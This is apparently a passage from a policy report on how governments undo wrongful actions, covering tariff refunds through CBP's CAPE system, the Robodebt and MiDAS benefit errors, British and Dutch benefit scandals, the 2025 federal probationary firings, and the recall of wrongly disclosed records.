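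Medical research is harder still to pause. In the Supreme Court case on the NIH grants, Justice Jackson relied on the lower courts' findings that interrupted studies would lose their validity, laboratories would kill their research animals, and trials of medicines would stop. If the researchers win damages three years later, the money may pay for a new study, but it cannot supply the measurements missing from the old one, a loss this report calls residual harm. The government can lose at most the money it pays out in the meantime.

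Suing later is also a more limited remedy than it seems. The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract, but Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* explains that the court cannot order the government to carry out the agreement in an ordinary contract case. Justice Jackson doubted that it could even award the researchers damages, since they alleged a breach of statute, not of contract. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote decided the case, replied that each court could give full relief on the claims that belonged to it. She acknowledged that a grantee might have to bring the two claims one after the other, but said Congress had set those conditions.

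Later decisions give both of them some support. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that grantees have six years to bring a claim for money. In February 2026, *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (Moore, 2026) allowed more than 300 restaurants and other businesses to pursue unpaid pandemic grants in the Court of Federal Claims. This shows that the route exists, but the ruling settled only that the case could go ahead, and it concerned a grant fund that Congress had created in 2021. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August 2026 another appeals court barred a mass freeze of grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out.

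Disputed money can sometimes be kept safe for whichever side wins. The Environmental Protection Agency put the money for one group of climate grants into Citibank accounts in the grantees' names and kept oversight through agreements with the bank, according to the National Law Review. When the agency later terminated $16 billion of these grants, much of the argument was over money that had left the Treasury but the grantees could not freely spend. Freezing such an account reduces the government's risk of never recovering the money. But frozen money cannot pay a laboratory's staff while the case continues, so a court that also wants to protect the research has to release enough to keep it going.

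## Restoring money the government has withheld or collected

When the government refunds money, it avoids most of the difficulty of recovering money from people who have already spent it. The government can pay, and it usually has records of whom it charged and how much. A bank transfer should therefore be more likely to correct a wrongful charge or withheld payment than any other kind of wrongful action.

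In 2026 the United States set out to refund a huge sum in tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down, and it returned most of the money within months. Benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan, Britain and the Netherlands made errors that involved far less money. They also paid people back, but some of the harm was much harder to repair.

### A ruling that moved no money

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs, which are taxes on imported goods, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. Although people made this policy decision, software did most of the collecting. For each shipment, the importer or its customs broker files an electronic record called an entry, with a code for every tariff that applies. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that collects tariffs, runs the system that checks the entry and takes the payment.

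On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs. The ruling annulled the tariffs, but Patently-O's *Forthwith, Part II* (2026) points out that the opinion did not mention refunds. The Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, was left to arrange them. On 4 March, Judge Richard Eaton ruled that every "importer of record", the business or person legally responsible for paying the tariff, was entitled to benefit from the Supreme Court's decision, as the National Law Review reported.

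Two days later CBP told him that it could not simply send the money back. More than 330,000 importers had paid about $166 billion on over 53 million entries, according to JD Supra's *CBP Proposes IEEPA Duty Refund Process*. CBP had processed refunds on only about 338,000 entries in all of fiscal year 2025, according to *Project TERRA*, a page from the Liberty Justice Center, which litigates against the tariffs. At that rate the refunds would have taken about 157 years.

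The agency had the money and the records but nowhere near enough capacity to process the refunds manually, so it decided to automate them as well. It estimated that this would save 4 million staff hours, or roughly a year's work for 2,000 people (EY, 2026).

### How the refund system works

CBP named the new software the Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries, or CAPE. Brandon Lord, the official in charge, described its four components in a sworn statement (Lord (2026), in *Declaration of Brandon Lord Responding to March 20, 2026 Court Order*), and GHY's *CBP Launches CAPE for IEEPA Duty Refunds* (2026), a customs broker's guide, explains what happens in each:

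1. The importer or its broker uploads a list of up to 9,999 entry numbers. The software checks that the file is in order and that the sender has the right to claim, then tests whether each entry is eligible.
2. For each eligible entry, the software deletes the code for the emergency tariff and recalculates the bill as if the tariff had never applied. The difference, plus interest, is the refund.
3. The software schedules the entry for "liquidation", the step at which CBP fixes the final amount due. If CBP has already liquidated the entry, the software does it again with the new figure. Staff can review entries before the result takes effect.
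4. The software adds up an importer's refunds, deducts anything the importer owes CBP, and sends the total to the Treasury, which pays it by bank transfer.

A refund usually arrives 60 to 90 days after CAPE accepts the claim. CBP can process refunds in bulk because each entry identified the importer and listed the emergency tariff under its own code. If CBP had recorded only one combined charge per shipment, someone would have had to work out how much of each charge was unlawful.

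CBP opened the system in phases, with the simplest entries first:

| Phase | Opened | Entries covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2026 | Most entries not yet liquidated, or liquidated within the last 80 days |
| 2 | 29 June 2026 | Entries whose details the importer had arranged to settle later and had not yet settled |
| 3 | 6 October 2026 | Entries past the final deadline, for importers who had sued and won a court order |

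By 11 September, CBP had sent about $122 billion in refunds to the Treasury for payment, according to GHY. That figure includes interest, so it can't be compared directly with the $166 billion, but most of the money was on its way back less than seven months after the ruling. The total has probably grown since, because CBP processed millions more entries in the third phase (Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*). Judge Eaton praised the agency for setting up the system so quickly.

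### Importers who are still waiting

Large importers were the first to be ready for refunds. Since February 2026, CBP has paid refunds only electronically, so an importer has to register a bank account to receive one. By late March, Lord stated, 26,664 importers had done so. They made up about 8% of those who had paid the tariffs, but they had paid about $120 billion, or $4.5 million each on average. The other 300,000 or so had paid about $150,000 each on average, and many had paid much less.

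Some of the later delays were clerical. In September, CBP was holding 20,184 refunds, worth about $1.3 billion, because it had no bank details for the recipients. About 85,000 of the 286,000 claim files importers had submitted failed the first check, often because an entry number was wrong or the file didn't match the template. Importers can correct such mistakes and resubmit the files.

They cannot correct a missed deadline. After CBP liquidates an entry, it has 90 days to change the result on its own initiative. CAPE stops accepting entries after 80 days to leave time for processing. Members of Congress complained in September that CBP had sometimes taken more than 90 days to approve an importer's account, so the importer missed the deadline before it could file. The members wrote that many of the firms at risk were small businesses with thin margins.

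Several importers anticipated this problem and, in December 2025, while the Supreme Court was still considering the tariffs, asked the Court of International Trade to stop CBP from liquidating their entries. The court refused, finding that they could not show irreparable harm because it thought it could order CBP to redo the calculation later and the government had said it would not object. This reasoning proved sound for importers who sued. *File Now* (Akers, Curtin and Shin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Judge Eaton ordered CBP to refund one plaintiff's old entries and indicated that he would do the same in about 3,700 pending cases. Importers who had not sued had no equivalent way to recover their money.

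### Should an importer have to sue?

The government argues that a court can order refunds only for the importers who are parties to the case. It relies on *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited "universal" injunctions, which protect everyone affected by a policy and not just the people who sued. Judge Eaton has ruled that those limits do not apply here. The importers argue that the trade court can order refunds for everyone because it has jurisdiction over customs matters nationwide (Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds*). The government's appeal is pending.

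Deadlines let an agency close its books eventually, and limiting a judgment to the parties stops a single judge from setting policy for the whole country. Barry Appleton, a law professor at New York Law School, thought the government probably had the better legal argument, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). But he objected to the result: "Getting it back should not turn on whether a business could afford to sue".

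His objection is persuasive because a separate lawsuit settles no question about the individual importer. The Supreme Court has already decided that the tariffs were unlawful, CBP's records show who paid them, and one judge issues substantially the same order in every case. Each suit still adds a lawyer's fee to the reversal cost. If the fee is $5,000 and the refund is $4,000, a sensible importer will leave the money with the government. Appleton also doubted that small companies could be expected to sue for money they did not know they were owed.

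A class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, may solve this. Judge Eaton worried at an August hearing that "tens of thousands of importers" might never get their refunds (Washington Examiner, *Judge mulls expanding refunds of Trump’s tariffs with class action certification*), and on 8 October he allowed a class action to go ahead. In November the class's lawyers asked him to order refunds for all its members, whether or not they had sued, and the government has until 9 December to respond (Rogelberg, 2026, *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion*). If the class action fails, importers will have to sue individually, and the two-year limit for the earliest entries runs out in February 2027, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

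### Why shoppers may get nothing

Refunding every importer in full would still leave out other people who bore the cost. Suppose an importer pays a $10 tariff on a lamp and raises its price to the shop by $6, and the shop then charges its customer $4 more. The importer has lost $4, the shop $2 and the customer $4. CAPE sends the whole $10 to the importer, who ends up $6 better off than if the tariff had never existed.

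CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* reports that CBP can refund only the importer of record, who can keep the money, though some companies have promised to share it with customers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase passed through to consumer prices. James (2026) cites this estimate in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, a report on a different tariff, which expired in July and which importers are now also suing to recover. She notes that the estimate concerns prices and does not predict what firms will do with their refunds.

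Money can be restored only if somebody can identify the person who is owed it, and no record shows that the shopper paid $4 more for a lamp because of a tariff. When a parcel carrier paid the tariff on an online order and billed the customer for it, the carrier's invoice shows whom to repay. For most other goods, the government would have to estimate how much of the tariff each firm passed on to its customers. That might be fairer, but it would delay refunds to firms that had absorbed the tariff themselves and needed the money.

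### Two systems that averaged people's earnings

In the tariff case, the software correctly carried out an unlawful policy. In Australia and Michigan, the software's own calculations were often wrong.

Australia pays unemployment and other benefits fortnightly, and a person's benefit falls as her earnings in that fortnight rise. But the tax office recorded income by the year. From 2016, a scheme known as Robodebt automatically compared the tax office's annual figures with the earnings people had reported each fortnight. When the figures disagreed and a person did not supply old payslips, the software divided her annual income equally among the fortnights she had worked, or among all 26, and treated the result as her actual earnings for each fortnight.

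A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an income of A$26,000 for the year. If the software averaged this over the whole year, it would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had correctly reported no earnings, and that she owed the government money. She would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from an employer that had closed. Before the scheme, a compliance officer would normally have asked the employer.

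The Federal Court recorded in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. To collect it, the government hired private debt collectors and seized tax refunds. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, and in May 2020 it announced that it would return the money. By then, someone who had paid in late 2016 had been without the money for about three and a half years.

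In a November 2020 settlement, the government agreed to add A$112 million, including legal costs, to the repayments. The lawyers divided the money according to how much each person had paid and how long the government had held it, much like interest. It averaged less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". The claimants' lawyers then used evidence from the commission to reopen the case. In September 2025, nine years after the automated notices began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

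No settlement could repair the worst harm. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Suicide rarely has one cause, and nobody knows how many deaths the scheme contributed to, but the commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. Many more people had lived for years believing that they had cheated the government, or that their neighbors thought they had.

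The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency began using in October 2013, made a similar mistake and also accused workers of fraud. It could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, including weeks when she was out of work. If the result did not match what she had reported, the software sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when she found a job. If she did not answer within ten days, the software could classify the case as fraud. She then owed the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest.

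The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. Still, an error rate of 44% suggests that officials often accepted the software's conclusions.

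Michigan stopped making these fraud findings automatically in 2015, finished the review in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. By then it had taken wages and tax refunds from people who owed nothing, and some had filed for bankruptcy. For years the state argued that they could not claim damages for losses beyond the refunded money. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2022, and in October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The ruling made compensation possible for a lost home or car, but compensation could not restore the home itself or the jobs people missed while an official record described them as frauds.

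### Families whom a match or a score picked out

Britain's child benefit error did less damage, largely because the sums were smaller and the correction came sooner. In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, began comparing child benefit claims with Home Office records of international travel. The benefit normally ends when a family moves abroad, and HMRC hoped to save £350 million over five years. It suspended payments to about 23,500 families after the records showed a parent leaving the country and not returning, and wrote to ask them for proof that they still lived in the UK.

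The travel records were incomplete. A family from Northern Ireland might fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border, leaving no record of the return. Other families had booked a flight and never boarded it. During a trial, HMRC had also checked whether the parent was still receiving wages from a British employer. That check would have cleared many of these families, but HMRC dropped it when it expanded the program.

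Journalists in Northern Ireland reported the problem in October 2025, about two months after the suspensions began. HMRC apologized, brought back the employment check and promised to pay whatever it had withheld. Its later figures showed that most of the suspended families had been entitled to the money. A parent with one child received £26.05 a week, or about £208 over eight weeks. Once repaid, a family with savings may have lost little more than an afternoon collecting letters from a school and a doctor, but for a family without savings, £208 can be the food budget for several weeks.

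The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved less automation but had far worse consequences. The Netherlands pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs in advance and can demand it back later. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk. For several years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores and could stop the payments.

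The model selected families for suspicion, but officials decided what happened to them next, and had also targeted many of the families without it. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud sometimes stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it. The authority also applied the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of her own share of the childcare bill, or could not document it, might have to return the whole year's benefit. Some families received demands for tens of thousands of euros. If an official labelled the parent's mistake deliberate or grossly negligent, the authority refused her a normal payment plan. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents who had their cases reviewed could still lose.

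A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The government offered each affected parent at least €30,000. The authority has since recognized more than 40,000 victims, and the cost of redress has grown into the billions. Paying the flat sum took relatively little work, but some parents waited years just for an official to assess what they had lost, because each full assessment meant reconstructing a family's finances from a decade earlier.

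More than 1,600 children of affected parents were living in care at some point between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. That figure does not show how many were separated from their parents because of the benefits authority's actions. When the same office compared the affected families with similar ones, it found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely overall. The scandal may still have led to removals in individual cases, and some parents say that debt, eviction and stress led directly to the loss of their children. If they are right, those families lost years together that a court cannot restore by sending the child home.

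### The same sum and the same year

Suppose a furniture importer and a family each lose $3,000 through a government error. After a year, each gets back $3,150, which is the original amount plus 5% interest.

The importer has annual sales of $5 million and an overdraft that costs 8%. It borrows $3,000 to cover the gap, pays $240 in interest and receives $150 in interest from the government. It is $90 worse off, and its accountant has lost a morning's work. If the government also paid 8%, the importer would not lose the $90.

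The family lives on $3,500 a month and has no savings, which is not unusual. In recent years the Federal Reserve's annual survey has found that more than a third of American adults would not cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent. If the family can put the $3,000 on a credit card at 24%, it pays about $720 in interest over the year and ends up $570 short. The government could cover that shortfall too by paying interest at the rate the family paid.

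But if the family's credit card is already at its limit, they might miss two months' rent, be evicted, and have to move the children to another school. The eviction stays on record and makes the next landlord wary. No interest rate can measure this loss, because interest is the price of borrowing and the family could not borrow. The $3,150 will help with a deposit on another apartment, but it cannot reverse the eviction. It also doesn't cover other common losses, such as skipped medicine, unpaid hours on the phone to the agency, or a year under suspicion of fraud.

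The government could compensate households for some of these losses, as Australia and the Netherlands eventually did, but someone has to establish what happened in each home. This is why the household cases continued for years after the agencies admitted their mistakes. CAPE could calculate an importer's refund from an entry number alone, but no database records how much a family lost when it was evicted.

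Waiting for a refund is harder for people and businesses without savings. A family with $20,000 in the bank could wait for its $3,000 much as the importer did. A two-person toy business that paid $150,000 in tariffs might have to close before its refund arrived, and the refund would then go to its creditors. An agency that returns the largest or easiest sums first will tend to reach those with savings first. CAPE did this, though no one intended it, because the importers with registered bank accounts and staff to prepare the files were mostly the ones that could best afford to wait.

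## Reinstating people who were fired

An employee who wins her job back usually also recovers her missed pay, a clean personnel record and her seniority. The federal Back Pay Act entitles her to what she would have earned, minus what she earned elsewhere in the meantime. If she missed $50,000 in salary and made $20,000 in a temporary job, she receives $30,000. The agency also counts those months as time worked, which affects her pension and her chances of keeping her job in later layoffs.

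Reinstatement may not restore the working life an employee had before being fired. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) fired Jessie Beck, a fisheries biologist, in February 2025, ten months into her job. She had been working with Alaskan fisheries on ways to harm fewer seabirds. By the time someone in her position returns, colleagues may have left and the project may have ended. The employee may also have taken another job or no longer trust the employer.

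### Why courts rarely stop a firing

American courts usually let a firing take effect while the employee challenges it. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, gave Jeanne Murray nine days' notice that she would be fired, four months into her one-year probation. She argued that officials had relied partly on her conduct in an earlier job, which would have entitled her to a detailed explanation and a chance to reply. A district judge blocked the firing until the official responsible testified, but the government refused to send him.

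The Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three. It reasoned that Murray's lost income was not irreparable harm, because the Back Pay Act would replace it if she won. The damage to her reputation was not irreparable either, because a finding that the agency had broken its own rules would correct it. The Court also gave weight to the government's freedom to manage its offices and to judges' traditional reluctance to force an employer and an employee to work together.

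The US Supreme Court left an exception for a "genuinely extraordinary situation" but did not define it. Lack of savings and difficulty finding another job do not qualify, "however severely they may affect a particular individual", because most fired people face these problems. The test treats an employee who can live on her savings much like one who will lose her apartment. The following year, an appeals court applied the test to overturn an order keeping a NASA employee in her job (Coleman (1975), in *Morgan v. C Fletcher*).

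The Court's reasoning assumes that somebody can correct the firing later. Murray had an appeal pending before the Civil Service Commission, which could not pause her dismissal but could order a remedy if she won. The Court contrasted her case with a merger in which one of the companies would have disappeared before the regulator could rule. It is much harder for a fired employee to recover lost pay if the appeals body will not hear the case, or to get the job back if the office no longer exists.

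### Twenty-five thousand firings by form letter

Probationary employees are mostly in their first year or two in a federal job and have fewer protections than established staff. On 20 January 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources office, told every agency to send it a list of these employees within four days. In mid-February, it directed agencies to fire all of them except the best performers in "mission critical" roles.

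OPM supplied a template letter that cited poor performance for everyone and left blanks for the name, job title and date. Agencies fired 25,406 people in less than a month, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Judge William Alsup found no mention of a performance problem for any of them in the government's record.

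Agencies could ask for exemptions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which was investigating two recent air crashes, wrote to OPM twice before it got permission to keep its 20 probationary employees. The National Science Foundation had decided to keep all of its probationary staff, but OPM told it to fire them.

Unions and nonprofit groups sued on 19 February, and Alsup soon issued a temporary restraining order against OPM's directive. OPB (2025) reported that by 3 March, less than two weeks after the firings, the National Science Foundation had reinstated all 86 people it had fired, with back pay.

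On 13 March Alsup ordered six agencies to reinstate the probationary employees they had fired. The Energy Department withdrew its dismissals the same day and told staff they would return to their previous positions (Trznadel, 2025, *Rescission of Notification of Termination During Probationary/Trial Period*). The White House press secretary called the order "absurd and unconstitutional" (Michigan Public, 2025). A judge in Maryland issued a similar order in a case brought by Democratic-led states. Agencies put many of the reinstated employees on paid leave instead of returning them to work. Alsup objected that this would not restore the public services his order was meant to protect.

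The Supreme Court suspended his order on 8 April. It found that the nonprofit groups whose claims supported the order probably lacked standing, the right to bring the case, but it did not decide whether the firings were lawful. An appeals court lifted the Maryland order a day later for a similar reason, and The Hill reported that no court order required the government to reinstate anyone at that point.

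Some agencies fired employees again after reinstating them. NOAA made its second dismissals retroactive to February, as if the employees had never returned (Government Executive, 2025). The health department issued layoff notices to more than 300 of the 2,400 probationary employees it had reinstated (Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers*, 2025).

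But Government Executive's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes* (2025) notes that other agencies left their reinstated staff in place. A union lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California Judge Near Retirement Contends With Shadow Docket* (2025) said that many probationary employees still had their jobs that September because of Alsup's first injunction. That injunction had been in force for 26 days. Where an agency had not wanted to fire its staff, a few weeks of protection may have been enough to save their jobs permanently.

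### Two reasons for not ordering people back

On 12 September 2025, Alsup ruled that OPM had no authority to direct the firings. He wrote that he would ordinarily have reinstated the probationers, but gave two reasons for not doing so.

He expected the Supreme Court to overrule him because he had concluded from its emergency orders, in this case and others, that it would not accept court-ordered relief on hiring and firing within the executive branch. That prediction would have been just as relevant a day after the firings, and it has no bearing on whether the employees could have gone back to work.

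He also thought that too much time had passed. The employees had "moved on with their lives and found new jobs", he wrote, and agencies had reorganized so much that many people would have no position to return to. In Michigan Public's *A judge ruled their firings were illegal*, Beck disputed that the employees had moved on. She said she would return immediately, "as would many, many others", and that many of those who had found work had taken pay cuts. Another fired employee, a 50-year-old specialist in health care technology, had not found a job.

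Alsup did not say how many people had moved on. He could have required agencies to offer the jobs back and let each person decide, but the abolished posts are a more serious obstacle. The agencies reorganized while the case was pending, and five of the seven months between the firings and the ruling came after the Supreme Court's stay. An agency can therefore reduce what a court can restore by carrying on with its plans during the lawsuit.

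Alsup ordered agencies to correct the personnel files rather than reinstate people. They also had to send each person a letter stating, "You were not terminated on the basis of your personal performance." He had required similar letters earlier, but agencies had added that they were writing only because of a court order they considered wrong. Beck called her letter "the apology/non-apology". Nextgov's *The Trump administration is considering notifying probationary employees they were fired* (2025) reported that in August the administration was considering letters telling people they had been fired for cause. Alsup's September order barred agencies from adding commentary like that in the earlier letters and from backdating second dismissals.

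Correcting the record matters more here than it would have for Murray, who mainly complained that her agency had skipped a procedure. These employees had a false statement about their work on file, an injury that Alsup thought "will persist for the working life of each civil servant". A letter may help in a job interview, though the applicant still has to bring up the firing. The letter does not replace seven months' pay, and the statute the unions sued under does not allow money damages.

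The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In August 2026 it argued that OPM had acted within its powers, that Alsup had lacked jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. The appeal is pending.

The other route to a remedy, an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, is blocked for now. The board, which took over appeals from the Civil Service Commission, decided it had no jurisdiction over the firing of about 2,000 probationers at the Interior and Homeland Security departments. The employees have appealed that decision (Doubleday, 2026, *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*). Their lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2026) argue that the dismissals were really layoffs, which the board can review. If the government wins both appeals, there may be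 no court or board left that can award many of these employees back pay. Their lost income, which the Supreme Court treated as recoverable in *Sampson*, would then be residual harm.

### How many people go back, and how many stay

The best-known figures on reinstatement come from American workers whose employers illegally fired them for union activity. The law professor Paul Weiler brought several studies together in *Promises to Keep* (1983). Only about 40% of the workers entitled to reinstatement took their jobs back, and nearly 80% of those who returned left again within a year or two, so only about eight in every 100 were still in their old jobs. Workers were more likely to accept if the offer came quickly.

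These studies are old, and they concern private employers who had broken the law to get rid of particular people and could make life unpleasant for those who returned. Studies of workers reinstated by arbitrators, usually in workplaces with an established union, have generally found that more of them go back and stay. A biologist whose own manager never wanted to lose her is probably more like the second group, though she could lose her job again if headquarters orders more cuts.

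Weiler's figures support Alsup's doubt that everyone would return, but they do not justify withholding the offer. Withholding it because 60% of people would decline would leave the other 40% without a remedy. Reinstatement may also help some of those who leave after a year, by giving them a salary while they find a better job.

Resignations also become hard to undo as time passes. In early 2025 the administration offered most federal employees several months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. When unions asked the First Circuit in July 2026 to revive their challenge to the program, a judge questioned the repercussions of cancelling it more than a year after employees had accepted (Law360's *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit*). Some employees would presumably want their old jobs back, but others had taken the money and made plans that depended on it.

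### A mistaken notice and a closed agency

On Friday, 10 October 2025, during a government shutdown, about 1,300 employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received layoff notices. Within about a day, the agency had withdrawn roughly 700 of them, according to the employees' union. The people notified by mistake included investigators of disease outbreaks and staff of the agency's weekly scientific bulletin. The health department later told a court that it had meant to send 982 notices across all its agencies but had sent about 1,760, which it blamed on data discrepancies and processing errors.

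The correction was easy because the layoffs had not yet taken effect. Federal employees normally receive 60 days' notice of a layoff, so the 700 still had their posts, pay and seniority when the second email arrived. The first email frightened them overnight, and some may have started looking for other work. The probationary employees had no comparable protection. OPM had advised agencies to dismiss them immediately, though it allowed up to four weeks of paid leave.

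The layoffs the government intended to make during the shutdown took longer to resolve. A court halted many of them, and the government dropped its appeal in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Lawyers Drop Appeal in Legal Battle Over Shutdown Layoffs*, 2026). By September the unions had reached a settlement, which People's World's *Federal worker unions get shutdown settlement win over Trump* (2026) called a big win.

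Fired employees may have no workplace to return to if their agency is dismantled, as happened to the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had more than 10,000 staff, most of them overseas. From late January 2025 the administration froze its spending, put most of its staff on leave and cancelled 83% of its programs. In February a federal judge declined to keep blocking the leave orders, partly because he thought the employees' lawyers had overstated the harm. In March another judge, Theodore Chuang, found that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. On 1 July the State Department took over the remaining programs.

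Customs and Border Protection was taking over USAID's headquarters, so Chuang required the government to ensure that the agency could move back in if the employees won. But an office building is one of the easier things to keep available. If a court ordered the government to reinstate a health officer who had run a malaria program in Mozambique, the State Department could pay her and find her a desk. To restore her position, it would also have to reopen the mission, rehire the local staff and persuade clinics to rely on American money again. The staff and clinics have made other plans, and no single court order can bind them all.

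USAID is therefore more like the disappearing company in *Sampson* than like Murray's dismissal. Each employee's loss, taken separately, may look like ordinary lost pay. Losing the whole organization is much harder to repair, but an individual employee may struggle to get a court to consider that loss.

### What software did in these firings

Officials made the main decisions in all these cases. The technology documented in the probationary firings was simple, consisting of lists of employees, a "daily tracker" of dismissals and a form letter. Alsup's findings do not describe an AI system choosing whom to fire. OPM had little need for one, because the rule was to dismiss anyone on probation who was not exempt, and a personnel database can apply that rule in seconds.

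Claims about more advanced software rest on press reports. In February 2025, *Wired* reported that engineers from DOGE were editing AutoRIF, an old Defense Department program that helps run layoffs. It added that the firings until then appeared to have been manual. The same month, NBC News cited unnamed sources who said an AI system would assess employees' replies to an email asking what they had accomplished that week. Neither report showed that the software had led to anyone's dismissal.

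The CDC notices come closest to a documented failure of automation, because the department blamed its data and processing. But a clerk could have caused the error by entering the wrong codes.

Better software might make such firings harder to challenge. Judge Alsup could see that the stated reason was false partly because everyone received the same one. A language model could write 25,000 different letters, each with a plausible criticism drawn from the employee's file, and a judge would then have to examine them one at a time.

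### The cost of keeping someone

The government argues that blocking a dismissal also does irreversible harm. It cannot reclaim wages an employee has worked for, even if a court later decides that it was entitled to fire her. In the Maryland case, officials complained of the work of issuing new badges, repeating training and re-enrolling people in benefits, which would be wasted if a higher court reversed the order. In *Sampson*, the temporary order protecting Murray was still in effect when the Supreme Court ruled, nearly three years after her agency tried to dismiss her from a job she had held for four months.

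The government's larger complaint is about control, because a president has four years to carry out a program and cannot recover a year spent working through officials who oppose it. In May 2025, the Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Trump v. Wilcox* when it let the president remove members of two independent boards while their cases continued. It thought the government risked more harm from keeping a removed official in power than she risked from being kept out. But in October 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, rejected the broadest version, that civil service law itself usurps the president's power, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*.

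The argument about wages is weaker than it appears because delaying a dismissal is expensive mainly when the dismissal was lawful. Suppose an employee earns $90,000 a year and a court delays her dismissal for four months. If the dismissal was lawful, the government has spent $30,000 on work it did not want, though the work probably had some value. If it was unlawful and the government had fired her at once, it could owe her up to $30,000 in back pay for no work. A court can take this into account by considering how likely the government is to win.

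The argument about control is strong for a senior adviser who drafts policy or handles secrets, but weak for a biologist trying to save seabirds from fishing gear. An agency that distrusts an employee can usually put her on paid leave during the case, which protects her income and keeps her away from decisions. However, taxpayers pay her salary while her work stops, as it would if she had been fired.

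## Recalling records that have been disclosed

An agency that sends a file to someone who should not have it still has the information but loses control over who else reads it and what they do with it. The agency does not regain that control when the recipient sends the file back, whereas the government can correct an overpayment to a pensioner by taking the money back.

Suppose a housing agency mistakenly emails a police department a spreadsheet of 5,000 tenants' addresses. By the end of the day, there are copies in the recipient's inbox, on the department's mail server and in that night's backup. An analyst has downloaded a fourth copy and merged it into a database of suspects. If the police delete all four, the housing agency can check that each is gone, but it cannot readily prove that nobody made a fifth. The analyst may also remember details from the spreadsheet, such as a particular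 tenant's move to Elm Street, and nobody can erase that memory.

Some disclosures are easy to correct. If a housing agency emails a spreadsheet of records to the wrong person, and the server's log shows that nobody has opened the email, deleting it removes nearly all the risk. Once someone has opened and forwarded it, full correction may be impossible. The agency may not notice that this has happened, because its own copy of the spreadsheet looks the same.

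### Partial remedies

The fastest response is to cut off access by closing accounts, changing passwords or shutting the link between two systems. This can take minutes and stops people from reading more, but it doesn't recover copies they have already downloaded. It works only if the agency knows every way to reach the records.

The agency can also ask the recipient to delete the data and have an official certify the deletion in writing. A court can punish the official if the certificate proves false, which encourages a careful search. But an honest official can vouch only for the copies she knows about, and many backup systems can't delete a single file before the whole backup expires. Deletion can also destroy the evidence of who read the file, so a court may want to seal one copy, with its access logs, before the recipient deletes the rest.

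A ban on use leaves the data with the recipient but forbids the recipient to act on them. It covers even copies that nobody has found, but it is hard to enforce. An officer who has seen an address in the disclosed data can look it up again in a utility company's records and cite those instead, and the person who lives there may never learn that the officer saw it in the disclosed data first.

Sometimes an agency can make the disclosed information useless, as a bank does when it replaces a stolen card number. The Social Security Administration can issue a new number to someone who is still being harmed by misuse of the old one. However, it links the two numbers in its records, and banks and other agencies still hold the old one. The new number also comes without a credit history, which can make it harder to borrow. An agency can't replace a fingerprint, a diagnosis or a date of birth. A person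 can change her address only by moving, which puts the burden of fixing the agency's mistake on her.

Deleting data does not change an AI model that has already been trained on it. A risk score built from unlawfully shared medical records will still reflect those records, and a language model may repeat passages from its training text. The surest remedy is to delete the model and train another without the data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had developed from users' photos without proper consent.

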